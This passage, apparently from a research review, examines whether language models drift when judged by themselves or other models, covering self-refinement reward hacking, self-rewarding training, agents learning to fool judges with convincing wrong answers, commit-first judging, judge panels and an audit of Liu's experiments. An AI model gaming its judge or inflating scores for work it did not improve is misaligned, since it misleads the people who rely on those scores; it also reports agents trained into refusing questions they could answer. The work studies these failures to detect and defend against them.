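Suppose 32 translations are equally good and the judge's scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest-scoring one will be overrated by about 10 points on average, no matter who wrote it. The table therefore supports the claim that selection amplifies a judge's errors, but it doesn't show that the errors are larger when the judge is also the author.

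Another test comes closer to isolating a model's preference for its own style. A separate translation system translated 100 Yoruba sentences, and GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini each paraphrased the results without trying to improve them. GPT-4 and Gemini scored the original translations too harshly, but all three models scored the paraphrases more generously relative to their true quality. The paraphrases were worse than the originals, yet the models scored them as improvements.

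Xu and colleagues also replaced the model's own feedback with feedback from an outside system. Bias fell and the translations improved. But the outside system could consult a correct human translation, which may explain the benefit. An outside judge without one might have done no better than the model itself.

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) used the same model as author and judge of college application essays. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each revised 23 human-written essays five times, with feedback and scores after every version. Three people also rated each version against the same criteria, without seeing the earlier ones. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores climbed well above the human ratings, which levelled off and then fell in the last round. Both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. In one example, the judge's feedback was that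 the essay needed deeper reflection. The author model added two sentences about how the experience had shaped the applicant's leadership, and the judge's score for depth rose from 7 to 9.

In a control condition, the same model judged each essay without seeing the earlier conversation, and its scores stayed close to the human ratings. The gap between the two was also statistically insignificant when author and judge saw different numbers of earlier versions. Sharing a model was therefore not enough to inflate the scores, and the shared conversation seems to have mattered more. Pan and colleagues suspect that the author and judge are misled by the same cues because they are the same model, but they couldn't test this because they never paired two different models. GPT-4 showed a smaller gap, and human raters also scored its later essays higher.

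More recently, Ng and colleagues tried self-refinement with their complaint-handling agents and found that it consistently lowered the judge's scores, often by making a reasonable reply worse. They didn't record whether the agents rated their own revisions more highly, so the result shows a failure of self-criticism but not a growing self-bias.

None of these refinement loops changes the model's weights, and the revisions don't carry over to the next task. The loops support the claim that models judging their own work reward changes that aren't improvements. Researchers have to train the next version of a model to find out whether it produces more of these changes.

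### When the judge changes with the agent

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B judge its own answers. They first trained it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to score an answer. The model then wrote four answers to each new instruction and scored each one three times from 0 to 5. They used DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to train a second model. That model wrote and judged the answers used to train a third, so the judge changed along with the agent.

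Self-judging could make drift worse, because a judge that develops a flaw will pass it on to its successor. Yuan and colleagues emphasise that the model could instead become a better judge as it gets better at following instructions. The model's ordering of pairs of answers matched human rankings 78.7 percent of the time before self-judging began, 80.4 percent after one round and 81.7 percent after two. The earlier training on scoring examples made a much larger difference, since a model without it matched the human rankings only 65.1 percent of the time.

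The answers also improved. The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9 to 20.4 percent. In a smaller blind comparison, the researchers also preferred the later models. So self-judging doesn't always reinforce bad habits faster than good ones, at least over two rounds.

The gains in judging skill don't rule out self-preference, though. People had written the answers in the ranking test, so a model could get better at judging them while still overrating its own. The scoring instructions may encourage this, since an answer earns the fourth of five points only if it is "clearly written from an AI Assistant's perspective". The model's answers also more than doubled in average length, and its scores on several standard tests of knowledge and reasoning fell slightly. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length bias may have played a part and leave open whether the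 model was exploiting its own scoring.

The loop also wasn't completely closed. During training, the researchers used Claude 2, a model from another developer, to compare successive versions and decide when to stop. This outside check, which a fully self-judged run would lack, could have prevented some of the damage that the argument predicts, even though Claude 2 didn't choose the training pairs.

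Later work tries to improve the judge directly. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes a method called Meta-Rewarding, which adds a "meta-judge" to assess the judge's verdicts and trains the model both to answer and to judge. The method is motivated by the concern that a judge that stops improving gives less useful feedback and becomes easier to exploit. But the same model answers, judges the answers, and assesses the verdicts, so a blind spot could affect all three roles. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge each step of a mathematical solution. The original self-rewarding method brought little improvement in mathematics, but mathematical problems have correct answers, which can expose a bad judge.

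### The missing comparison

To show that self-judging causes more drift, researchers need to run the same loop with a judge from another model family. Pan and colleagues didn't use such a judge, and Xu and colleagues gave theirs the correct translation. Yuan and colleagues used an outside model only to decide when to stop.

A fair test could use two models of similar skill from different families, A and B. Each would serve as the agent twice, once with itself as the judge and once with the other model. The tasks, the rule for selecting answers and the conversation history that the judge sees would stay the same. Let $D_{AB}$ be the drift of agent A with judge B, measured by how far the judge overrates the agent's later answers compared with human ratings or correct answers. The effect of self-judging is then

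$$\frac{D_{AA}+D_{BB}}{2} - \frac{D_{AB}+D_{BA}}{2}$$

A positive result would support the view that self-judging causes more drift. Both models appear as judges in each half, so a constant difference in their strictness cancels out. The inflation from picking the highest score should largely cancel too, as long as the two judges are about equally accurate.

Liu's experiment with DeepSeek-chat included both self-judging and outside judges, but its coupling coefficient doesn't show whether the answers got worse. If self-judging gave the agent the same bad habit on every kind of task, the coefficient would be close to zero.

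## The view that the judge's competence matters more than its identity

The two views above explain drift by the judge's relationship to the agent. A third view attributes it to a limitation that judges of every family share. Unless a judge has the correct answer or works it out, it can only go by how convincing an answer looks. An agent that learns from such a judge learns to write convincing answers, whether or not they are right, and a judge from another developer will probably reward them too. On this view, developers should care more about whether the judge can do the task than about who made it.

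### Self-judging with a hidden answer key

The main evidence comes from *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, in which Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 models on their own verdicts on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Zhou used the known correct answers only to measure the effect of training, and neither the agent nor the judge saw them. In each round, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 problems and judged whether each answer was correct. Zhou then trained it with DPO on pairs of one answer it had accepted and one it had rejected.

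When the model judged its own answers to 1,319 new problems, the share it accepted rose from 0.716 to 0.938, averaged over three runs. The share that were correct went from 0.209 to 0.202.

Accuracy was this low because Zhou made the agent answer in a fixed format without reasoning first, which left many wrong answers for the judge to accept. When Zhou ran a control that rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones and changed nothing else, the gap between pass rate and accuracy barely moved and accuracy rose by about three points. This shows that the judge's verdicts caused the inflation, not the training method.

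### Where the gap comes from

The pass rate has two parts, the right answers that the judge accepts and the wrong ones that it accepts. Let $a$ be the agent's accuracy, FPR the false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers accepted) and FNR the false-negative rate (the share of right answers rejected). Then

$$\text{pass rate} = a(1-\text{FNR}) + (1-a)\,\text{FPR}$$

and subtracting $a$ from both sides gives

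$$\text{pass rate} - a = (1-a)\,\text{FPR} - a\,\text{FNR}$$

Before training, accuracy was 0.209 and the judge accepted 0.651 of the wrong answers and 0.964 of the right ones, so the false-negative rate was 0.036. The gap was therefore

$$0.791 \times 0.651 - 0.209 \times 0.036 = 0.507$$

Adding the accuracy back gives 0.716, the measured pass rate. More than two-thirds of the final gap of 0.735 thus existed before training. The judge already accepted about two in three wrong answers, and training raised that to nine in ten.

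Since the false-positive rate can't exceed 1, the gap can't exceed $1-a$, which was 0.791 here. An agent that gets most problems right leaves few wrong answers for the judge to accept. When Zhou let the model reason on a variant of the mathematics test, its accuracy was 0.836, so the gap could be at most 0.164, and it was only 0.086. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, accuracy was 0.893 and the gap was slightly negative because the judge rejected more right answers than it accepted wrong ones. High accuracy limits the gap but doesn't make the judge reliable. In the reasoning test, the judge still accepted 54 percent of the wrong answers after training.

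The ceiling on the gap is arithmetic, since no pass rate can exceed 1. Starting accuracy predicts that ceiling only if accuracy holds steady during training, and sometimes it falls. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small Qwen2.5 models on the same kind of problem with GRPO and a frozen judge. With a 1.5B Qwen judge, the 0.5B agent's accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.09 while the judge came to accept nearly every answer. The resulting gap was about 0.91, compared with the limit of 0.67 implied by the starting accuracy.

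### The same answers before other judges

Zhou next gave Qwen3-4B's answers to judges that were not used in the training. The table shows the share of wrong answers each judge accepted. The last column divides the rise in that share by the largest rise possible, because a judge that already accepts most wrong answers has little room to get worse.

| Judge | Before training | After training | Share of possible rise |
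|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (self-judging) | 0.651 | 0.906 | 73% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.585 | 0.833 | 60% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.569 | 0.766 | 46% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.764 | 0.918 | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.480 | 0.568 | 17% |
| Panel: Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 0.438 | 0.552 | 20% |

After the training, every judge accepted more wrong answers, including judges from other model families and a Qwen model more than three times the agent's size, so the agent hadn't just found a quirk in its own judging.

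Identity still changed the size of the rise, which was 26 points for the self-judge, 15 for Gemma and 9 for Llama. But Gemma had little room to rise and is among the Qwen judges in the last column, so Llama is the exception. Llama wasn't a much better judge, though. It was stricter with all answers, accepting only 75 percent of the right ones before training and 65 percent afterwards. After training, it accepted right answers only 8 points more often than wrong ones, compared with 6 points for the self-judge.

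A judge's strictness can depend heavily on its prompt. When Zhou used Llama to judge computer programs, it accepted 10 percent of the correct ones under a strict prompt and 97 percent under a balanced one. In *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), where judges could consult a reference answer, the same Llama model was 14 points more lenient than Claude Opus 4.8, and the gap was the same for every model family. Judges can therefore differ a lot in strictness without favouring models from their own family.

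Zhou also trained the Qwen agent with Llama as its judge from the start. The final gap was 0.40, compared with about 0.61 under self-judging on the same 128 test problems. This is the closest anyone has come to the missing comparison described earlier, and the outside judge did better. But the rates in the table imply that the gap under Llama was already smaller before training (about 0.33 against 0.51 on the full test), so much of the difference may come from Llama's strictness. Zhou also had Llama judge itself, which had a weaker effect than self-judging did for Qwen, but doesn't report the fourth pairing, a Llama agent with a Qwen judge. Llama initially accepted 13 percent of its own wrong answers and 48 percent of Qwen's. A judge that favored its own answers would accept more of its own, unless its mistakes were easier to spot.

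### Why a panel may not help

The strictest possible panel of three families still accepted 55 percent of the wrong answers in the run shown above, and 65 percent on average over three runs. Zhou explains this with a model in which each wrong answer has a single level of plausibility, $s$. Every judge $i$ has a probability $q_i(s)$ of accepting the answer, which never falls as plausibility rises, and for a given $s$ the judges decide independently. Then

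$$\mathbb{E}_s[q_1(s)\,q_2(s)\,q_3(s)] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_s[q_1(s)]\;\mathbb{E}_s[q_2(s)]\;\mathbb{E}_s[q_3(s)]$$

The left side is how often all three judges accept a wrong answer, and the right side is how often they would if their errors were independent.

Suppose half of the wrong answers are clumsy and half are convincing, and each of three judges accepts 20 percent of the clumsy ones and 80 percent of the convincing ones. Each judge then accepts half of the wrong answers. If their decisions were unrelated, all three would accept the same wrong answer 12.5 percent of the time. Because they respond to the same plausibility, the figure is 26 percent, and it rises to 51 percent if training makes every wrong answer convincing. A majority vote also accepts more wrong answers as they become more convincing, as does any other rule in which an extra vote to accept never counts against an answer.

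The measurements fit this model, but shared plausibility explains only a small part of the panel's failure. All three judges accepted 581 of the wrong answers, while three judges with the same false-positive rates but independent errors would all have accepted about 497. The panel did badly mainly because each judge accepted most wrong answers on its own.

Training directly on the panel's verdicts raised the share of wrong answers the panel accepted from 41 to 73 percent. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which wasn't on the panel, rose from 56 to 85 percent.

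The weak point is the assumption of one common scale. Judges can have opposite preferences, as Soumik found with long and short answers. If one judge prefers a feature that another dislikes, the inequality may not hold. A single scale may still be a fair approximation for mathematics, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that judges from different families often make the same errors on fixed questions.

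### Making the judge answer first

When Zhou told the judge to solve the problem itself before scoring the agent's answer, the judge still accepted 71.9 percent of the wrong answers. Zhou then used commit-first judging, which requires the judge to write down its own final answer before it uses the agent's, and accepts the agent's answer only if the two match. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2 percent.

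An example from Wang shows why commit-first judging can work. Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The agent correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 but gave their sum as 31, and a Qwen2.5-7B judge accepted the answer. A commit-first judge that solved the problem correctly would have written 41 and rejected 31, even if the agent's working looked sound.

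A commit-first judge accepts a wrong answer only if it has made the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on the problems the agent gets wrong. Qwen3-4B solved 93 percent of the problems alone, which puts the limit at about 7 percent. The judge that was merely told to solve the problem first had a false-positive rate far above this limit, so the agent's answer must still have influenced it.

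The test had only 128 problems, so 1.2 percent means about one wrong answer. Zhou credits the improvement to the judge committing first, but the rule for accepting an answer also changed, from the judge's own score to an exact match. The result did carry over to a Llama judge, whose false-positive rate was 3.5 percent. On the full test, a judge that never saw the agent's answer accepted about 1 percent of the wrong ones. When Zhou used this version as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The reward kept the agent from fooling the judge, but the agent's accuracy in mathematics stayed roughly flat.

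These results also depend on the judge being much more capable than the agent, which is unusual. Both were the same model, but Zhou had stopped the agent from reasoning, so it solved about 20 percent of the problems, while the judge could solve 93 percent. If both can reason, a self-judge is more likely to repeat the agent's remaining mistakes.

A formula from Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, helps to separate the two influences. Suppose a judge works out its own answer and accepts only a match. Let $c$ be the probability that its answer is right, and $\rho$ the probability that it makes the same mistake as the agent when the agent is wrong. The probability that it scores a right answer above a wrong one, counting ties as half, is

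$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + c - \rho)$$

where 0.5 is no better than chance. Competence enters through $c$, and identity through $\rho$, which should be higher for models that learned from similar data. A judge that is right 70 percent of the time scores 0.85 if it never shares the agent's mistakes and 0.70 if it always does. At 93 percent, the range is only 0.965 to 0.93. The better a commit-first judge is at the task, the less its family can matter. No such limit protects a judge that goes by plausibility.

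As expected, Chen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet, judging without reference answers, was a better judge where it could solve more of the questions. On research mathematics with five options per question, it solved 27 percent, close to the 20 percent that guessing would give, and its verdicts separated right from wrong answers no better than chance. On factual questions, it solved 57 percent and its verdicts had an AUC of 0.735. The researchers then let judges decide which changes to an agent's written instructions to keep. A judge that had passed their test on the factual questions accepted no harmful changes, while one that had failed accepted a third of them. But the agent did no better with the judge that passed than with random decisions. That judge had also rejected 44 percent of the useful changes, and the experiment had only three runs.

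### When the judge's own answer is wrong

In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) studied what happens when the judge can't reliably do the task. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote solutions to small Python tasks, eight at a time for twelve rounds. Half of each solution's score came from tests visible to the search, and half from the judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Each new batch started from the two best solutions. Gozel used hidden tests to count the solutions that scored at least 0.8 but didn't fully work.

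Two of the four tasks were too easy to produce any such solutions. The other two gave opposite results, shown here for two runs of 96 solutions each:

| Task | Ordinary judging | Commit-first judging |
|---|---|---|
| Merging intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Parsing durations | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

The interval task was to merge ranges of numbers that overlap or touch. The winning solution also merged 1–2 with 3–4, which don't touch. The ordinary judge explained what the faulty line did and cited it as a reason for full marks. Commit-first judging removed the problem because the judge's own solution was correct.

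On the duration task, the judge's own solution accepted badly formed input, so solutions with the same flaw could score well and correct ones lost their advantage. In one run, the agent's solutions ended with the same hidden-test score as the judge's, 0.667, while their judge-based score was 0.99. In the other run, their hidden-test score recovered to 0.958. An agent can therefore learn a mistake from a judge that looks competent, and the mistake doesn't show up in the judge-based score.

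Claude Haiku 4.5 did better than Opus, the larger judge, on the interval task. Under ordinary judging, Haiku was fooled by only 4 of 96 solutions. When Gozel asked each judge to solve the task three times, Haiku succeeded every time and Opus once. Neither solved the duration task. Competence here is specific to the task, and a model's size or price may not predict it.

Gozel recommends this test as a quick check before using a judge, but three attempts are too few to estimate reliably how often a judge succeeds. If Opus solves the interval task one time in three, it would have a correct solution in both commit-first runs only one time in nine. Either Opus is better than the test suggests or the clean result in the table was lucky. Gozel also ran the main conditions only twice and the smaller judge once. All the models were Claude models, so the study doesn't compare model families. Gozel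 is also founding a company that assesses automated judges.

Commit-first judging is not yet common. Gozel examined 24 default judge prompts for tasks of this kind in eight widely used evaluation frameworks, and none used it. Nine included instructions to work through the problem with the candidate's answer already in view, the approach that had failed in Zhou's test.

### How much competence explains

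Wang compared judges from several model families while keeping the training method the same. For each of twelve pairings of a small Qwen agent with a frozen judge, Wang measured how well the judge told right from wrong answers before training, and how much its false-positive rate later rose as a share of the possible rise. Judges that were more accurate at the start generally had smaller rises, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between the two measures.

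With the 0.5B agent, the share was 0.37 for a 7B Qwen judge, 0.67 for an 8B Llama judge and 0.85 for a 7B OLMo-2 judge. The Qwen judge, which came from the agent's own family, was the hardest to fool. It was also the most accurate at the start, with an AUC of 0.885 against 0.842 for Llama and 0.829 for OLMo-2, which fits the competence view. But the small difference in accuracy between the Llama and OLMo-2 judges hardly explains why OLMo-2 was fooled so much more easily. Something else about the models must matter too, and Wang's design can't identify it.

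*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against the competence view. The study tested 37 models on nine sets of problems with known answers. Models that solved problems better were also more accurate judges overall, but they accepted a larger share of wrong answers from themselves and their own family, and a slightly smaller share from other families. Filtering answers with a judge helped most when the judge came from another family and least when a model judged itself.

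This suggests that identity may matter more as models improve, though part of the effect could come from the difficulty of the problems. A strong model's mistakes are mostly on hard problems, where mistakes are harder to spot, so a strong self-judge faces a tougher test than a weak one. Lu and colleagues also didn't train any agent on the verdicts.

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) report results from 814 training runs that complicate the competence view in another way. Their agents could answer trivia questions or say "I don't know" for half a point. Lenient judges taught the agents to answer everything, so the researchers also used stricter ones. One strict judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. The Llama agent then refused to answer 98 percent of the new questions of this kind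 that it had previously got right. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it correctly answered 94 percent of the questions it had refused.

This is a clear case of preference drift, since the agent's willingness to answer changed much more than its knowledge. The judge's ignorance doesn't fully explain the drift. The judge put the probability that Rome was the capital of the Roman Republic at 0.96, but the strict threshold required more than 0.98. Judges from four developers doubted the same kind of question, and a majority vote of five judges still led the two agents to refuse 85 and 95 percent of the questions about these capitals.

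A much stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, avoided this damage, but the agent learned little of what the judge knew. On new questions, it corrected only about one more answer in a hundred than agents trained without any outside knowledge. A competent judge may be valuable mainly because it does less harm.

The agents trained without outside knowledge learned from their own earlier answers. Before training, each agent answered every question 32 times, and any answer it gave at least 20 times became the key for that question. This resembles commit-first judging, with a fixed copy of the agent as the judge. On a scale from 0 to 100, these agents scored on average within 0.2 points of agents trained with the real answer key, and they refused to answer only about a tenth of the questions about former-state capitals they had known. Self-judging can therefore work without a more knowledgeable judge.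 It worked less well when an agent was overconfident. The Qwen agent was overconfident on one set of questions and scored 3.4 points lower there than its counterpart trained with the real key.

### Tasks without a right answer

The competence view is hardest to apply to matters of taste. Two judges can prefer different essays without either being wrong, so there is no false-positive rate to measure. Commit-first judging also has no correct answer to match, so a judge that wrote its own essay and accepted only similar ones would impose its style on the agent. Liu's eleven strategies differ mostly in presentation, so a judge's competence at mathematics is a poor predictor of which ones it will favour.

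Even a good reference answer can mislead a judge when many answers are acceptable. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested judges that looked for errors in news summaries. Showing the judges the original article made their error reports more accurate, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82 percent of that gain. On questions with a single answer, a reference usually helps. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), Qwen3-14B accepted 10.3 percent of wrong answers when it had the answer key and 45.7 percent when it didn't.

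A judge's identity may matter more when there is no answer key. When judges picked the better of two answers, *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found family preference in all four model families it tested. Some judges are still easier to exploit than others. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared small judges that reasoned before giving a verdict with small judges that didn't. Agents trained with either kind earned very high scores from their own judge. By the end of training, a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, rated the agents trained with non-reasoning judges very poorly. Its ratings of the agents trained with reasoning judges also fell, but less. These low ratings could partly reflect gpt-oss-120b's own preferences.

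## Whether near-zero drift under self-judging is stability or a failed measurement

The strongest evidence that self-judging protects an agent from drift is a single result from Liu's original experiment: when DeepSeek-chat judged itself, the coupling coefficient γ was zero in 29 of 30 runs. A zero could mean that training on one kind of task had no effect on the agent's preferences in another. It could also mean that the verdicts never changed the agent's weights. Liu's follow-up papers from June 2026 give good reasons to suspect that the second explanation is correct.

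### The June audit

In the audit, Liu collected results from eight conditions, all with DeepSeek-chat as the agent and thirty rounds per phase. Four showed strong carry-over between text and visual tasks, and four showed almost none. The last column of the table gives the average γ over the runs in which γ was not zero, a figure that isn't in the audit.

| Judge | Runs | Mean γ, text to visual | Runs with γ = 0 | Mean γ of the other runs |
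|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May | 8 | 1.176 | 0 | 1.18 |
| GPT-4o-mini, real images | 10 | 1.145 | 0 | 1.15 |
| Qwen3.7-plus | 8 | 1.059 | 0 | 1.06 |
| DashScope (Alibaba's service) | 10 | 1.082 | 1 | 1.20 |
| Qwen-plus | 30 | 0.187 | 25 | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek-chat (self-judging) | 30 | 0.033 | 29 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o, June | 8 | 0 | 8 | – |
| GPT-4o, June, equal steps for wins and losses | 8 | 0 | 8 | – |

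Whenever γ wasn't zero, it averaged between 1.0 and 1.2 in every condition (last column). The conditions differ mainly in how often γ was exactly zero. When DeepSeek judged itself, γ was zero in 29 runs and as high as with an outside judge in the one other run. If self-judging really caused less drift, we would expect many small values instead, such as 0.1 or 0.3.

Liu also lists the factors that differed between conditions:

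| Comparison | What differed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o in May and in June | Version |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Judge, version, input (text or images) |
| Qwen3.7-plus and Qwen-plus | Judge, version, number of runs |
| Outside judges and self-judging | Judge, version, number of runs |
| Unequal and equal steps | Version, step sizes |

The version differs in every row, so no comparison isolates the effect of which model judges which. The list also omits the service that relayed the calls, which may matter more than any of the listed differences.

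Liu noticed that batches of eight or ten runs tended to show strong carry-over while batches of thirty showed little, and suggests that many kinds of measurement depend on sample size in this way. But the runs are independent, so adding more can't change the earlier ones. A longer batch does give an account more time to run out of credit or reach a usage limit.

### A changed model or a broken connection

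In GPT-4o's eight runs in May, γ from text to visual tasks was between 0.738 and 1.741. In June, it was exactly zero in both directions in all eight runs. Liu reports that chance would produce such a large difference less than once in 10,000 tries and calls a silent update to the model "the only plausible explanation", but the test doesn't show what changed.

For both batches, Liu requested the same dated version of GPT-4o through api2d, a gateway, which is a company that resells access to several developers' models through a single connection. On 27 June, Liu requested that version through another gateway, DMXAPI, and γ averaged 0.986 from text to visual and 1.170 in the other direction. Liu then ran five more tests with the usual steps and five with equal steps for wins and losses. Both sets gave averages between 0.9 and 1.3, and none of the ten runs gave zero.

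If OpenAI had changed GPT-4o in June, the change should also have affected the second gateway, DMXAPI, unless OpenAI had reversed it by then or DMXAPI was serving a different version. A fault in the connection through the first gateway, api2d, or in the script that used it, would be a simpler explanation. Liu concludes from the later runs that carry-over is "not a proxy artifact". Those runs show that strong carry-over doesn't depend on api2d, but they also make it more likely that the zeros depended on it.

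Liu describes the 27 June test as a replication through the official API, although DMXAPI is also a gateway. In the same paper's limitations section, Liu acknowledges not attempting an official replication. According to *EPC*, nobody has repeated the GPT-4o measurements through OpenAI's own service. *EPC*'s main table of reference values includes the May result for GPT-4o but omits the June zeros, so a reader using it as a baseline would see only the strong effect.

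Gateways also don't always serve the model a customer requests. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found widespread substitution among the gateways it audited. One gateway's "GPT-5" matched the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a much smaller model, and another's "GPT-4o-mini" matched Qwen2.5-7B. The paper identifies the gateways only by letter, so we can't tell whether Liu's were among them. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes how to detect substitution from the text alone. An auditor asks for random outputs, and each model's biases help identify it. The test can also estimate the share of requests a gateway diverts to a weaker model.

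A substitute judge would still return verdicts, so substitution alone wouldn't explain the zeros. But if the judge was substituted, some of the strong results attributed to GPT-4o may have come from another model.

### What an exact zero requires

For γ to be exactly zero, the eleven weights produced by thirty rounds of training must be identical to the eleven produced by sixty. Because the agent draws its strategies at random, this should almost never happen. Liu doesn't make this argument, but readers can check it from the published formulas.

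This is true under either of the update rules that appear in the papers. In the audit, Liu describes a multiplicative rule, while *EPC* gives an additive one. If a strategy starts at one eleventh and wins sixteen times in a row, its final weight is

$$\frac{1.08^{16}}{1.08^{16}+10} = 0.255 \quad\text{(multiplicative)}$$

$$1-\frac{10/11}{1.08^{16}} = 0.735 \quad\text{(additive)}$$

The reported weight of 0.484 for "step by step" after sixteen rounds is possible only under the additive rule, so the audit probably describes the rule incorrectly.

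Liu attributes the zeros at fifty rounds per phase to the agent settling on the same strategy whatever it trained on first. The most extreme case would be an agent that draws the same strategy in every round and always wins. Under the additive rule with thirty rounds per phase, that strategy would have a weight of 0.910 after thirty rounds and 0.991 after sixty. The other ten would share the rest equally, and γ would be 0.09. With fifty rounds per phase, γ would be between 0.01 and 0.02, depending on how the software applies the minimum weight, so even complete agreement would not bring it exactly to zero. Under the multiplicative rule, thirty rounds per phase would give a γ of 0.82, even though the agent favoured the same strategy throughout.

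Liu's control runs point the same way. When the agent trained on more tasks of the same kind, its weights still changed measurably.

The easiest way to get an exact zero is for the weights never to change. All eleven strategies start at one eleventh, so if no verdict takes effect, every phase ends with the same weights and γ is zero in both directions. *EPC*'s version of the software records a tie and leaves the weights unchanged whenever it can't read the judge's reply as "A" or "B". The judge can write only ten tokens (words or parts of words), so a reply that began by discussing both answers might be cut off before it reached a verdict. An empty reply or an error message could also produce a tie. *EPC* asks researchers to report how often ties occur, but its table of results gives no tie rates.

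### Where the zeros occur

The Qwen-plus results provide the clearest sign of missing updates. Liu's original test with this judge stopped after seven runs, when the account ran out of credit. The five runs with a non-zero γ averaged 1.119 from text to visual and 0.988 in the other direction. Adding 25 zeros to those five results gives these averages over thirty runs:

$$\frac{5\times 1.119}{30}=0.187 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{5\times 0.988}{30}=0.165$$

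These are exactly the averages that Liu reports for thirty Qwen-plus runs in the audit. They are unlikely to match by coincidence, so the audit's thirty runs probably include the original five, plus 25 runs with zero. Liu may have added credit to the account and then obtained only zeros, or the script may have continued without credit and recorded each failed run as a zero. The second explanation seems more likely to me, because the first requires the judge's influence to have disappeared just when the credit ran out.

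The self-judging runs show a similar pattern. Only the first of the thirty runs had a non-zero γ. If every run had the same small chance of showing carry-over, a single exception would come first only one time in thirty. A fault that began after the first run would explain why only that run had a non-zero γ.

The audit's calibration test compared the judge's preferences with correct answers. For the run with GPT-4o as the judge, Liu reports a concentration index of zero and an accuracy of zero, and excludes the run as a "data artifact". An index of zero means that all eleven weights were equal, as they were at the start. DeepSeek-chat averaged 93 percent accuracy on these tasks when it judged itself, so it probably didn't get everything wrong when GPT-4o was the judge. At least one of the zeros in Liu's tests therefore seems to have come from a failed experiment.

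None of this proves that the self-judging zeros were failed measurements, but other self-judging runs make them hard to accept as stability. In the calibration test, the concentration index averaged 0.741 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 0.195. An index of zero would be 3.8 standard deviations below the average, but no value in a sample of ten can be more than about 2.85 away. No run therefore had an index of zero, and the weights changed in all ten. They also changed when Liu had three copies of DeepSeek-chat judge themselves in the later network experiment.

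Liu could probably settle the question quickly by checking the stored weights, which the audit used to calculate Jensen-Shannon divergences for both the June GPT-4o runs and the self-judging runs. If the weights in the zero runs are all 0.0909, the updates never happened. If one strategy has almost all the weight, Liu's explanation that the agent settled on it becomes more plausible. The judge's raw replies would also show whether the connection was lost or the program couldn't read the answers. Liu promises to publish the code and data once the paper is accepted.

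### Could DeepSeek tell the answers apart?

Liu offers a different reason to doubt the zeros. DeepSeek-chat may have been unable to tell its own answers apart, so the agent could learn nothing from the verdicts. Liu calls this a floor effect and cites as evidence a calibration error of 0.31, the average gap between how often a strategy won and how often its answers were correct. Liu therefore advises developers to check self-judging against an outside measure of quality.

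The advice is sensible, but the calibration error is weak evidence for it because it compares win rates, which are relative, with accuracy, which is absolute. If every strategy is right 93 percent of the time, a fair judge should choose each one in about half of its comparisons, leaving a gap of about 0.43, which is worse than DeepSeek's. The test also had only sixteen rounds per run for eleven strategies, so most strategies had one or two comparisons and their win rates were largely luck.

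A judge that can't tell answers apart but still has to choose would choose almost at random, and random choices move the weights, so they wouldn't produce zeros. The floor effect could explain the zeros only if DeepSeek usually refused to choose or replied in a form that the program couldn't read.

A test on 27 June makes even that less likely. *EPC* reports that when DeepSeek judged a Qwen agent through DeepSeek's official service, γ averaged 0.893 over five runs from text to visual tasks. DeepSeek could therefore return verdicts that changed an agent's weights. If near-zero drift were a general property of DeepSeek as a judge, it should have appeared here too.

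This is also the closest that Liu's work comes to the crossed design described earlier, in which two models each judge themselves and each other:

| | DeepSeek agent | Qwen agent |
|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek judge** | 0.033 | 0.893 |
| **Qwen judge** | 0.987 | Not reported |

The only low drift figure in the table is the one where DeepSeek judges itself, which is consistent with self-judging preventing drift but doesn't establish it. That figure comes from thirty runs in May, while the other two come from replications on 27 June, and the software and the model behind the "deepseek-chat" label may have changed in between. The top row also changes both the agent and its relationship to the judge. Qwen's answers may have differed more from one strategy to another, which would have made them easier to compare. Without a test of Qwen judging itself, there is no way to separate the effect of self-judging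 from the effect of having DeepSeek as the agent.

Repeating the DeepSeek self-judging runs with the June setup would be more informative than adding another outside judge. If γ were again zero and the logs contained normal verdicts, Liu's original claim would be much stronger, but a γ close to 0.9 would undermine most of it.

### Do the verdicts follow length?

Even when the weights change, they may reflect answer length. For the audit, Liu collected sixty answers, ten for each of six strategies, and compared their length with the weight each strategy had gained. The rank correlation across strategies was about 0.89, above the threshold of 0.7 that Liu had set in advance as a sign of trouble. "Step by step" had both the longest answers on average and the highest weight.

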